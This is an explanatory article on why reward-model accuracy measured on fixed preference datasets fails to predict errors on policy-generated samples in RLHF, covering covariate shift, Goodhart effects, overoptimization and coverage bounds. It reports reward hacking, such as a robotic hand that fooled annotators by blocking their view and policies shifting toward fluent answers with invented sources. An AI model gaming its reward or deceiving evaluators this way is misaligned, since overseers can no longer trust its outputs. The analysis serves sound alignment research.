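# How reward model errors shift between fixed datasets and policy-generated samples

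## What does a reward model's accuracy measure, and on whose responses?

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how good a person would judge the response to be. Developers of language models use reward models because training needs far more judgements than people could supply. They usually measure a reward model's quality by its accuracy, which is the share of response pairs that it ranks in the same order as the people or other judges who labelled them. That share depends on which pairs are in the test set, and during the language model's training the reward model has to score responses that no test set contained.

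Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides into three processes: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and optimizing a policy against the reward model. The policy is the language model in training, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. According to the paper, Paul Christiano and colleagues popularized the current form of RLHF in 2017, and in practice developers repeat the three processes many times.

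### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Developers start with a language model that already predicts text well and fine-tune it on example prompts with good answers (supervised fine-tuning). They then sample two responses to each of many prompts and ask annotators which one is better. The data policy is the model or mixture of models that wrote those responses. In the textbook pipeline it is the fine-tuned model, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) lists other origins for the rejected responses, including earlier checkpoints, deliberately adversarial generators and human writers. The source of the responses limits what a reward model can learn from the labels. If every rejected response is plainly bad, the reward model may learn about format and refusals but very little about subtle falsehoods.

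The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, connects the labels to scores. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has some true reward $r^*(x,y)$, and that the chance of an annotator picking $y_1$ over $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

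Equal rewards give a coin flip, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Nobody observes $r^*$. The reward model $r$ is a neural network, often the fine-tuned model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, and training adjusts it until the observed labels are as probable as possible. This amounts to minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

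where $y_w$ is the response the annotator picked, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset.

Zhao calls this logistic regression on reward differences and points out that adding the same constant to every score for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. The zero level is therefore arbitrary for each prompt, and a score of 4 on one prompt against 2 on another doesn't show which response is better. Only scores for the same prompt can be meaningfully compared, so it is natural to test whether the model orders pairs of responses correctly. The loss is also an expectation over $\mathcal{D}$, so it has no term for a response that the data policy would never generate. The network still returns a score for such a response, but the score is an extrapolation.

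### Putting the scores to use

In policy-gradient training, the current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the responses that scored better than expected more probable. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) limits how far a single update can move the policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt and estimates the expected score from the group. With either method, each update slightly changes the policy's distribution, and the reward model next scores responses sampled from the new distribution.

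Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy being trained and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a fixed model that normally comes from supervised fine-tuning. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows when $\pi$ often produces responses that $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ would hardly ever produce. Its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. Training maximizes the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence, so a larger $\beta$ penalizes drift from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ more heavily.

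Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the distribution on which the reward model is accurate and to preserve variety in the responses. The penalty can do the first only if the reference policy resembles the data policy, which the formula doesn't guarantee. If the preference data came from other models, the penalty may keep the policy close to a distribution on which the reward model was never accurate.

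The penalized objective has an exact solution, which shows how strongly scores act on the policy:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a score advantage of 0.5 for one response over another multiplies its odds by $e^5$, about 148, whether or not the higher score is correct.

Best-of-N selection uses the reward model without training anything. A fixed policy writes $N$ responses, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The procedure still defines a new distribution, that of the winners, and the literature commonly gives its divergence from the original policy as

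$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

which is about 6 nats for $N = 1{,}000$ and about 10 for $N = 60{,}000$, the largest value that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tried. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the expression is an upper bound and not, as many papers had it, an equality. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Its true divergence can never exceed $\log 2$, roughly 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. If no single response has probability above $\delta$, the gap is at most $2N(N-1)\delta$, so the formula is nearly exact for long free-form answers and can be badly off where the model keeps repeating one short reply. Divergence is also a poor currency for comparing methods: Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning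 uses up far more of it than best-of-N does for a similar amount of optimization.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the route that skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues took the exact solution above and solved it for the reward, which gives $\beta \log \big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. In a Bradley-Terry comparison of two responses to one prompt that extra term cancels, so the policy itself can go into the preference loss:

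$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad h(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The quantity $h$ is the policy's implicit reward, and it takes the place of the reward model's score in the earlier loss. The loss can be minimized by gradient descent on a fixed dataset, without sampling from the policy. It still matters for DPO who wrote the responses in that dataset. When the policy that wrote them was not available as the reference, the original DPO method first trained a substitute on the preferred responses, to reduce the mismatch between the reference and the data. The implicit reward also ranks pairs of responses, as an explicit reward does, so it too has an accuracy.

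### One reward model, many accuracies

For a finite test set, accuracy is a count. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives the usual version: one point for each pair in which the preferred response gets the higher score, half a point for a tie, divided by the number of pairs. The more revealing definition is the one that Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, use, because it has a slot for the source of the pairs. For a prompt $x$ and a distribution $\mathcal{P}$ over pairs of responses,

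$$\mathrm{acc}_{x,\mathcal{P}}(r) = \Pr_{\{y,y'\}\sim\mathcal{P}}\Big[\operatorname{sign}\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big) = \operatorname{sign}\big(r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y')\big)\Big]$$

and the accuracy over a set of prompts is the mean. A reward model therefore has as many accuracies as there are distributions $\mathcal{P}$ (and sets of prompts) to put into the formula. Four of them often pass under the one name:

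- Accuracy on the data policy's responses. Developers hold back part of the preference dataset and test on it, so the test pairs come from the same source as the training pairs.
- Accuracy on a public benchmark. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, assembled 1,865 prompts with responses from 20 models and some human writers. Most of the test asks for the one correct response out of four, so guessing earns 25%, against 50% on pairs. Some of the wrong answers come from models under instructions to insert subtle factual errors, or from prompts that the benchmark's makers had altered to produce off-topic replies.
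- Accuracy on the initial policy's samples, that is, on pairs from the model about to undergo training.
- Accuracy on the current policy's samples, at whatever step training has reached.

Held-out data and public benchmarks both give a static accuracy, measured on a fixed set of pairs. On-policy accuracy, in the strict sense, is measured on the current policy's responses, so it changes as the policy changes even if the reward model stays the same. It matters more directly to policy-gradient training than static accuracy does because, as Razin and colleagues note, the reward model there scores only the current policy's outputs. Measuring it requires sampling and labeling new responses at every stage of interest.

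The numbers can lie far apart before training has taken a single step. Razin and colleagues fitted one reward model to pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and prepared to use it on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. It ordered 76.2% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly and 58.7% of pairs sampled from the Pythia model, where a coin would manage 50%. (Their table labels the lower figure "on-policy", but it describes the initial policy only.)

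Unfamiliar responses don't explain the whole 17.5-point drop. In the same experiment, a reward model fitted to the Pythia model's own samples reached only 66.0% on them. About 7 points of the drop therefore seem to come from training on different responses. The other 10 or so suggest that these pairs are harder to judge, perhaps because two samples from one small model tend to be about equally good. The model fitted to Pythia samples did worse on UltraFeedback, at 63.0%, so which of the two reward models is more accurate depends on the distribution of responses used to test them.

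In the textbook pipeline, the fine-tuned model serves as the data policy, initial policy and reference policy, so a reward model's accuracy on a held-out test set is a fairly good guide to its accuracy at the start of training. It becomes a less reliable guide as training continues. If a reward model orders 76% of held-out pairs from the data policy correctly, its developers may not be able to infer much about the share it will order correctly among pairs that the current policy writes thousands of updates later. Even on well-chosen pairs, accuracy is an incomplete guide to how well the trained policy will perform; *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive correlation between the two.

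### Who decides which response is better?

Accuracy is defined in terms of the true reward $r^*$, which is unknown. Human labels can stand in for it, but following a policy through training requires labels at every checkpoint, which soon becomes prohibitively expensive. Gao and colleagues instead treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward, which they called the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and held out 10% for testing. On the rest they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimized policies against the proxies. Because the gold model can score any response at almost no cost, they could measure the gold reward throughout optimization. It rose at first and later fell while the proxy's score kept rising, an effect called overoptimization.

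Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that in this design a small model imitating a large one stands in for a large model imitating human judgement, which is more complicated still. The design is still standard, now with larger models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label 300,000 pairs and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them.

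A gold model is itself a reward model trained on a fixed set of comparisons, so it may err on unusual responses for the same reasons as the proxy. If both overrate long answers, a policy that learns to ramble will look successful, and the experiment will understate the damage. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models among the reasons their results might not carry over to real settings. If the gold model makes errors that the proxy doesn't, the experiment will count some of the proxy's correct judgements as errors. Both distortions are probably small near the data policy's responses, but they should grow as the policy moves away from them, where the experimenter most needs the gold model to be accurate.

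Going back to human judges would not settle the matter, because they also make mistakes. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people checking model-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. They also describe a simulated robotic hand trained from human feedback on two-dimensional images. The hand learned to place itself between the viewer and an object instead of grasping it, and the annotators could not tell the difference. A reward model that reproduced their labels perfectly would have scored 100% accuracy, even though the annotators had mistaken this behavior for grasping.

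## Why do a reward model's errors change when the policy writes the responses?

The reward model usually stays frozen while the policy trains, so it gives a response the same score at step 10,000 as at step 1. Its error rate changes only because the mix of responses changes. If the policy that generated the dataset wrote a certain kind of bad answer once in a thousand responses, overrating that kind of answer barely lowers the reward model's accuracy on held-out responses from that dataset. But if the current policy writes it half the time, about half the rewards used in training are too high.

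A reward model's error rate rises for three reasons as the mix of responses changes. First, its parameters are a compromise that suited the policy that wrote its training responses. Second, optimization selects responses that the reward model scores too highly. Third, a trained policy's responses may be closer together in quality, which makes them harder to rank.

### A compromise that suited the data policy

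Covariate shift occurs when some inputs become more or less frequent while the correct output for each input (or its probability) stays the same. Here the input is a prompt with two responses and the output is the annotator's choice. Annotators would judge any given pair as before, but the pairs are different. Whether this hurts depends on the model. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, call a model correctly specified if some setting of its parameters reproduces the true function exactly, and misspecified otherwise. They expect any model used in practice to be misspecified to some degree.

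Suppose that quality depends only on length, and that a response of $\ell$ hundred words has true reward $4\ell - \ell^2$, which rises up to 200 words and falls after that. Suppose the reward model can represent only straight lines, $r = a\ell$. If the data policy's responses all have fewer than 200 words, the longer response in every pair is better, so the best-fitting $a$ is positive. A policy trained on this score will write longer responses. Once its responses are all between 200 and 400 words long, the shorter response in every pair is better, and the reward model ranks every pair wrongly. The best-fitting line for these new pairs slopes downward. Adding more pairs of responses under 200 words would not correct the error, because it would only make the estimate of the upward slope more precise.

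Gao and colleagues also use length as an example. In other experiments, they had seen their optimized policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

Ackermann and colleagues make the argument general. Write $\mathcal{L}_\pi(\theta)$ for the expected preference loss of a reward model with parameters $\theta$ on pairs sampled from a policy $\pi$. With unlimited data from the data policy, training arrives at $\theta_{\text{data}}$. The current policy $\pi$ calls for $\theta_\pi$:

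$$\theta_{\text{data}} = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\pi_{\text{data}}}(\theta), \qquad \theta_\pi = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\pi}(\theta), \qquad \mathcal{L}_\pi(\theta_{\text{data}}) \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}_\pi(\theta_\pi)$$

The inequality holds because $\theta_\pi$ is defined as the minimizer of the loss on both sides. The two sides are equal when the current policy is the data policy, which is typically true only for the first update. After that, the ordinary fit is an inconsistent estimator of $\theta_\pi$, so more data doesn't bring it to the right value. The policy gradient uses the reward model's scores, so it generally becomes inconsistent too. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that RLHF may fail to reach the best policy even with unlimited preference data and training.

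This argument shows only that a gap exists, and the gap could be tiny. Estimating its size takes worst-case bounds and experiments. A toy experiment by Sugiyama and colleagues shows that the gap can be large even when the inputs change only mildly. They fitted straight lines to 150 noisy points on a curve, with training inputs centred on 1 (standard deviation 0.5) and test inputs centred on 2 (standard deviation 0.25). They first chose among several candidate lines by ordinary cross-validation, which tests each candidate on held-out points from the training region. The chosen lines had an average squared error of 0.356 on the test inputs. When they weighted the held-out points to resemble the test region, the error was 0.077. Noise alone accounts for about 0.06 of each figure.

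So the held-out points made the chosen line look better than it was, and they also led to choosing a bad line when a good one was available. A developer who picks between reward models by their held-out accuracy runs the same risk.

### When would more data be enough?

The modern treatment of covariate shift goes back to Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). When the model is misspecified and the sample is large, the best fit weights each observation by how much more common its input is in the target population than in the sample. The ordinary unweighted fit is best if the model is correctly specified, even though the inputs have shifted.

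Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, proves the second half in a few lines. Take a single pair of responses. Let $p^*$ be the true distribution of the annotator's choice and $p_\theta$ the reward model's prediction. The expected loss exceeds its minimum by

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[-\log p_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[-\log p^*] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, p_\theta) \;\ge\; 0$$

which is zero when the prediction is exactly right. If the model can represent the truth, the true parameters minimize the loss on every pair at once. The policy only determines how much each pair counts in the average, and when every term is already at its minimum the weights make no difference. A misspecified model can't reach the minimum everywhere. It accepts larger errors on rare pairs in exchange for smaller ones on common pairs, so the frequencies decide where the errors go. In the length example, a reward model with an $\ell^2$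 term could recover the whole curve from short responses, including the decline that none of them show.

Ackermann and colleagues assume that reward models are misspecified, meaning that the network cannot represent human judgement. This assumption may not hold for models with billions of parameters, because a large network can approximate nearly anything, but that argument relies on unlimited data. A language model gives every possible response a probability above zero, so unlimited data from the data policy would eventually include everything the current policy writes. As Zhao points out, though, the probability of a whole sequence can be extremely small. A dataset of 100,000 pairs will most likely contain no example of a response type that occurs once in a million samples, and a flexible network can fit the dataset perfectly while giving that type almost any score.

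The labels can also fail to determine the correct reward for common responses. Gao and colleagues imagine a dataset in which longer answers are better because they are more informative. If length and informativeness always go together, the labels are equally consistent with rewarding either one. The network can represent either reward, and the data can't show which is right. The two features first separate when a policy learns to pad its answers, making them longer without making them more informative.

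Large reward models may therefore err as much from having too little data as from being unable to represent the true reward function. One of Gao and colleagues' results points that way. When they kept the reward model at 12 million parameters and trained it on more comparisons, the optimized policies reached higher gold rewards with less overoptimization. If the small network's only problem had been that it couldn't represent the gold model, more data of the same kind should have stopped helping fairly soon.

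### High scores are partly luck

Errors can also grow when every response is familiar to the reward model. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits it into four types and describes "regressional" Goodhart as the simplest and the only unavoidable one. In this type, selecting for a high score also selects for the error in the score.

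Let the score be $S = R + Z$, where $R$ is the true reward and $Z$ is noise independent of it. Both are normally distributed with mean zero across the policy's responses to a prompt. The task is to find the expected true reward of a response whose score is $s$. Since $Z$ is independent of $R$, the covariance of $R$ with $S$ is just $\operatorname{Var}(R)$. Define

$$k = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(R,S)}{\operatorname{Var}(S)} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(R)}{\operatorname{Var}(R)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

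The remainder $R - kS$ has zero covariance with $S$. For jointly normal variables this makes it independent of $S$, so knowing the score doesn't change its mean of zero. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid S = s] = k\,s$$

The factor $k$ is the shrinkage factor, the share of a high score that is real on average.

Suppose $R$ and $Z$ both have variance 1, so that $k = 1/2$, and consider best-of-16 selection. The highest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.77, and the scores have standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so the winner's score averages about 2.5. Its true reward averages about 1.25, which leaves an average error of 1.25, even though the error averages zero across all responses. With 1,000 responses, the winner's score averages 4.6 and its true reward 2.3. This can happen even when all the responses come from the data policy.

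The noise model also links shrinkage to accuracy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* derives the accuracy as an integral and evaluates it numerically, but the integral has a simple closed form:

$$\mathrm{acc} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_Z}\right)$$

where $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_Z$ are the standard deviations of the true reward and the noise. Equal variances give 75%, which would be a respectable result for a reward model on many preference datasets. An accuracy of 90% corresponds to $k \approx 0.90$, and 60% to $k \approx 0.10$, so at 60% only about a tenth of a winner's apparent advantage is real.

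*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayesian reasoning can correct for it. If the developer knows $k$, multiplying every score by it removes the overstatement, but the same response still has the highest score. The ranking changes only if some responses have noisier scores than others. For example, a score of 3 with $k = 0.25$ becomes 0.75, while a score of 2 with $k = 0.5$ becomes 1.

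In this model, the expected true reward keeps rising with the score however hard the selection, though only half as fast as the score when $k$ is one half. Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall, so they concluded that either the noise violated the model's assumptions or some other type of Goodhart effect was present. They attributed most of the decline to "extremal" Goodhart, in which optimization moves the responses to a region where the old relation between score and quality no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant include misspecified models in this category. For example, a low-degree curve fits the observed region well, but selection moves toward the region where the neglected terms matter. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation.

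The decline may have another cause that doesn't require a new region. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and discrepancy, but varies how the discrepancy is distributed. Normally distributed errors do little harm. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. Very large errors are then common enough that an extreme score is more likely to come from one of them than from extreme quality. Accuracy on the bulk of a test set may not reveal this, because it counts huge and small errors alike.

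*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* offers some evidence that independent normal noise describes reward model errors fairly well in some cases but not others. The researchers trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, treated one as the gold model, and ran best-of-N selection using the others as proxies, with N up to 1,280. When the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, the gold reward hardly fell as N increased. When it was trained on data with 15% of labels flipped, the gold reward fell noticeably for nearly all the proxies, including some with accuracies similar to those in the first case, so accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

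### Similar responses are harder to rank

Training is meant to remove bad responses. If it succeeds, the ones that remain are closer together in quality, and the formula for accuracy shows what follows. Keep the noise at a standard deviation of 1 and let the spread of true rewards shrink:

| Standard deviation of true reward | Pair accuracy | Shrinkage factor $k$ | Average true gap within a pair |
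|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 75% | 0.50 | 1.13 |
| 0.50 | 65% | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 58% | 0.06 | 0.28 |

The reward model is equally noisy in every row, and only the pairs get harder to rank. Human labels also become less reliable. Zhao warns that labels for pairs that are too similar may be noisy and expensive. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator shown two responses whose true rewards differ by 0.28 picks the better one only 57% of the time, so even a perfect reward model would agree with the label only that often.

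The table simplifies by holding the noise fixed. Selection by the reward model also reduces the spread of the errors, since most winners have positive errors, but accuracy still falls. In the best-of-16 example with equal variances, the reward model orders about three quarters of pairs correctly before selection, but only about two thirds when the pairs are winners from separate batches of 16 for the same prompt. A winner of modest quality needed a large positive error to be selected, while an excellent one needed little, so differences in quality and error partly cancel. The winners' scores end up close together while their true rewards still differ.

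A drop in accuracy like this can look worse than it is. In the bottom row of the table, the reward model is wrong on 42% of pairs, but the two responses differ little in quality, so choosing the worse one does little harm. The errors mainly harm further training, because with $k$ at 0.06, about 94% of any advantage in score is noise, and updates based on the score mostly reinforce that noise.

How much real policies narrow has to be measured, because it can't be derived from the formula. The Pythia experiment described earlier doesn't measure it, because its pairs came from the model before any training against the reward.

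### The same scores on a different mix of responses

A small example shows how far a reward model's accuracy can fall even when its scoring function stays the same. Suppose every response to a prompt is one of three types. Type A is careful, type B is vague, and type C is fluent but cites invented sources. The reward model badly overrates type C.

| Type | True value | Score | Share under the data policy | Share under the current policy |
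|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| C | −0.5 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

Suppose we sample two responses independently and keep the pair only if their types differ, since neither response is better when both are the same type. The reward model ranks A and B correctly relative to each other, but ranks both incorrectly against C.

Under the data policy, the chance of drawing one A and one B is $2 \times 0.49 \times 0.49 = 0.4802$. The chance of A with C is $2 \times 0.49 \times 0.02 = 0.0196$, and B with C is equally likely. The accuracy is

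$$\frac{0.4802}{0.4802 + 0.0196 + 0.0196} = 92.5\%$$

Under the current policy the three probabilities are $0.035$ for A with B, $0.42$ for A with C and $0.06$ for B with C. The accuracy is

$$\frac{0.035}{0.035 + 0.42 + 0.06} = 6.8\%$$

The scores of A and B are exact and the score of C is 2.5 too high, so the average overstatement is 2.5 times the share of C. This overstatement grows from $0.02 \times 2.5 = 0.05$ to $0.60 \times 2.5 = 1.50$. Over the same period, the average true value falls from 0.48 to 0.05 while the average score rises from 0.53 to 1.55, so someone watching only the score would think training was going well.

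The numbers for the current policy are plausible. If the data policy also serves as the reference policy, the exact solution of the penalized objective with $\beta = 0.27$ is roughly 37% A, 1% B and 62% C. Optimization shifts the policy toward type C because the reward model's error gives that type the highest score.

The standard deviation of the true values rises from 0.51 to 0.71, and each time the reward model prefers C to A, it picks a response whose true value is 1.5 lower, so narrowing plays no part here. In the normal noise model, accuracy falls toward 50% as differences in quality shrink, but never below it. An accuracy of 6.8% on the current policy's pairs therefore means that the reward model has a systematic error, and that the policy has shifted toward responses that trigger it.

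The example assumes that C gets the wrong score. The cause could be a network that can't represent what is bad about invented sources, or a dataset with too few examples of them. At a 2% share, C appears in only 7.5% of the mixed pairs, so a developer who saw 92.5% accuracy would have little reason to suspect that all the errors were of one kind.

### New prompts and new preferences

A reward model's accuracy can also fall without any optimization by the policy, because users may ask different questions from those in the dataset. A reward model trained on requests for summaries may judge code poorly, even if the code comes from the policy that wrote the dataset's responses. This is also covariate shift, because the prompt is part of the input, but a penalty on the policy's drift doesn't reduce it. Ackermann and colleagues leave it out of their analysis by keeping the distribution of prompts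 fixed. An experimenter can separate the effect of new prompts from the effect of a new policy by sampling from the old and new policies on the same prompts.

The people who judge responses, or their standards, may also change. For example, the developer may ask annotators to value brevity, or may hire specialists instead of generalists. The correct label for an old pair then changes, which Zhao and others call concept shift. Neither a correctly specified model nor reweighting the old data solves this, because the old labels reflect the previous standards.

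Concept shift is easy to confuse with the effects of optimization, because developers usually collect labels for the new policy's responses months after the original labels and often from different people. If accuracy drops from 76% to 65%, either could be responsible. Developers could help separate the two by asking the new annotators to relabel a sample of the old pairs. If the annotators mostly repeat the old labels, preferences probably haven't changed much, and the drop has more to do with the responses.

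Optimizing for annotators' preferences can lead a policy away from what people want, even if those preferences don't change. Gao and colleagues treat the mismatch between labels and human intent as a separate source of overoptimization, which their experiments don't capture. For example, annotators who can't spot an invented source would have missed it in the original dataset too. That did little harm while such answers were rare, but once the policy writes them often, the same annotators will repeat the mistake in new labels.

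## How large can the error on policy samples be when the error on the dataset is small?

In the example with careful, vague and falsely sourced answers (types A, B and C), the reward model overrated the data policy's responses by 0.05 on average and the current policy's by 1.50. For any reward model and any two policies, a short calculation gives an upper bound on how much the average error can grow. It uses only the size of the reward model's errors on the data policy's responses and a measure of how far the current policy has moved from the data policy.

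### A ceiling on the average error

Let $\epsilon(x,y) = r(x,y) - r^*(x,y)$ be the error in a score. The importance weight $w = \pi/\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the probability of a response under the current policy divided by its probability under the data policy. Multiplying and dividing by $\pi_{\text{data}}$ turns an average over the current policy's responses into a weighted average over the data policy's:

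$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\epsilon] = \sum_y \pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}\,\epsilon(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[w\,\epsilon]$$

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is never larger than the product of the two root mean squares. Therefore

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\epsilon]\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\epsilon^2]}$$

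*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) proves this bound for RLHF and combines it with the errors from sampling too few prompts and responses.

In the example the weights are 0.71 for A, 0.10 for B and 30 for C. The mean squared weight is

$$\frac{0.35^2}{0.49} + \frac{0.05^2}{0.49} + \frac{0.60^2}{0.02} = 18.26$$

and type C accounts for 18 of it. Only C has an error, of 2.5, so the root mean squared error on the data is $\sqrt{0.02 \times 2.5^2} = 0.354$. The ceiling is $4.27 \times 0.354 = 1.51$, and the actual average error is 1.50.

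The ceiling is this tight because the weights and the errors line up. Since the weights average 1 over the data policy's responses, there is also an exact formula:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\epsilon] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\epsilon] + \operatorname{Cov}_{\text{data}}(w, \epsilon)$$

In this example, the policy's average error is $0.05 + 1.45$, where the first term is the average error on the dataset and the second is the covariance between weight and error. The correlation between weight and error is 0.997. If the policy had drifted equally far in a direction unrelated to the errors, the covariance would be near zero and the average error would stay near 0.05. Optimizing against the reward model tends to make the covariance positive because it favors overrated responses.

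The bound is hard to use as a practical check. It assumes that $r$ and $r^*$ share a scale, while preference labels leave the zero level of each prompt open, and Tang and colleagues note that the squared error is typically not observable from such labels. A developer has an accuracy instead. The same argument works for the share of misordered pairs, but the weight of a pair is the product of two responses' weights, as Ackermann and colleagues write it, so the mean squared weight becomes $18.26^2 \approx 333$. In the example, 3.9% of all pairs from the data policy are misordered. The ceiling for the current policy is then $\sqrt{333 \times 0.039} = 3.6$, which is useless for a proportion that can't exceed 1. (The true figure is 48%.)

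A change in prompts can increase the error further. Tang and colleagues show that the error on policy samples is at most the error on the dataset multiplied by one factor for the change of prompts and another for the change of policy. If coding requests made up 5% of the dataset but make up half of the prompts in policy training, the first factor is 2.3. Combined with the factor of 4.27 for the policy, the error on policy samples could be almost ten times the error on the dataset.

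### Why a small KL divergence is not enough

Theorists call the mean squared weight the coverage coefficient or concentrability coefficient. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, define it as

$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[w^2]$$

$C^\pi$ is 1 when the two policies are identical, and a high value means poor coverage. Subtracting 1 gives the chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[(w-1)^2]$, which is 17.26 in the example. Huang, Zhan and colleagues define the divergence with an extra factor of one half, and Tang and colleagues use "coverage coefficient" to mean the square root of $C^\pi$.

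The KL divergence is the current policy's average of $\log w$, while the coverage coefficient is its average of $w$. Because of the logarithm, very large weights raise the KL divergence much less than they raise the coverage coefficient. In the example, the KL divergence is 1.81 nats, about the same as for best-of-16 selection (1.84 nats). Best-of-16 has a coverage coefficient of only 8.3, by the formula $N^2/(2N-1)$, which holds when no two scores tie. So two policies with nearly the same KL divergence can have coverage coefficients that differ by more than a factor of two.

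The coverage coefficient can be very large even when the KL divergence is small. Suppose the data policy writes a certain kind of answer once in a million responses and the current policy writes it 1% of the time, with everything else in the old proportions. The KL divergence is 0.08 nats, and the coverage coefficient is about 101. If the data policy wrote that answer only once in a trillion responses, the KL divergence would still be only 0.22 nats, but the coefficient would be 100 million and the upper bound on the policy error would be 10,000 times the data error. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) states that $D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le \ln(1+\chi^2)$, so a small chi-squared divergence guarantees a small KL divergence, but the reverse is not true.

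If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the policy that maximizes the usual KL-penalized objective can have weights as large as $\exp(R/\beta)$. Huang, Zhan and colleagues show that adding a chi-squared penalty lowers this limit to roughly $1 + R/\beta$. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit falls from about 22,000 to about 11. They argue that the chi-squared divergence is the right one to penalize because it measures how far a reward model's accuracy carries over to another policy. Their analysis assumes that the reference policy is the data policy, and the two must still be similar when a chi-squared penalty is used.

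A similar calculation says when a rise in the score guarantees a rise in true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from the correlation $\rho$ between the two on the reference policy's responses, here again the data policy's. Rescale both to have mean 0 and variance 1 there, and call them $S$ and $T$. Then $S = \rho T + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,U$, where $U$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and by Cauchy-Schwarz the current policy can't move the average of $U$ by more than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. For positive $\rho$, it follows that

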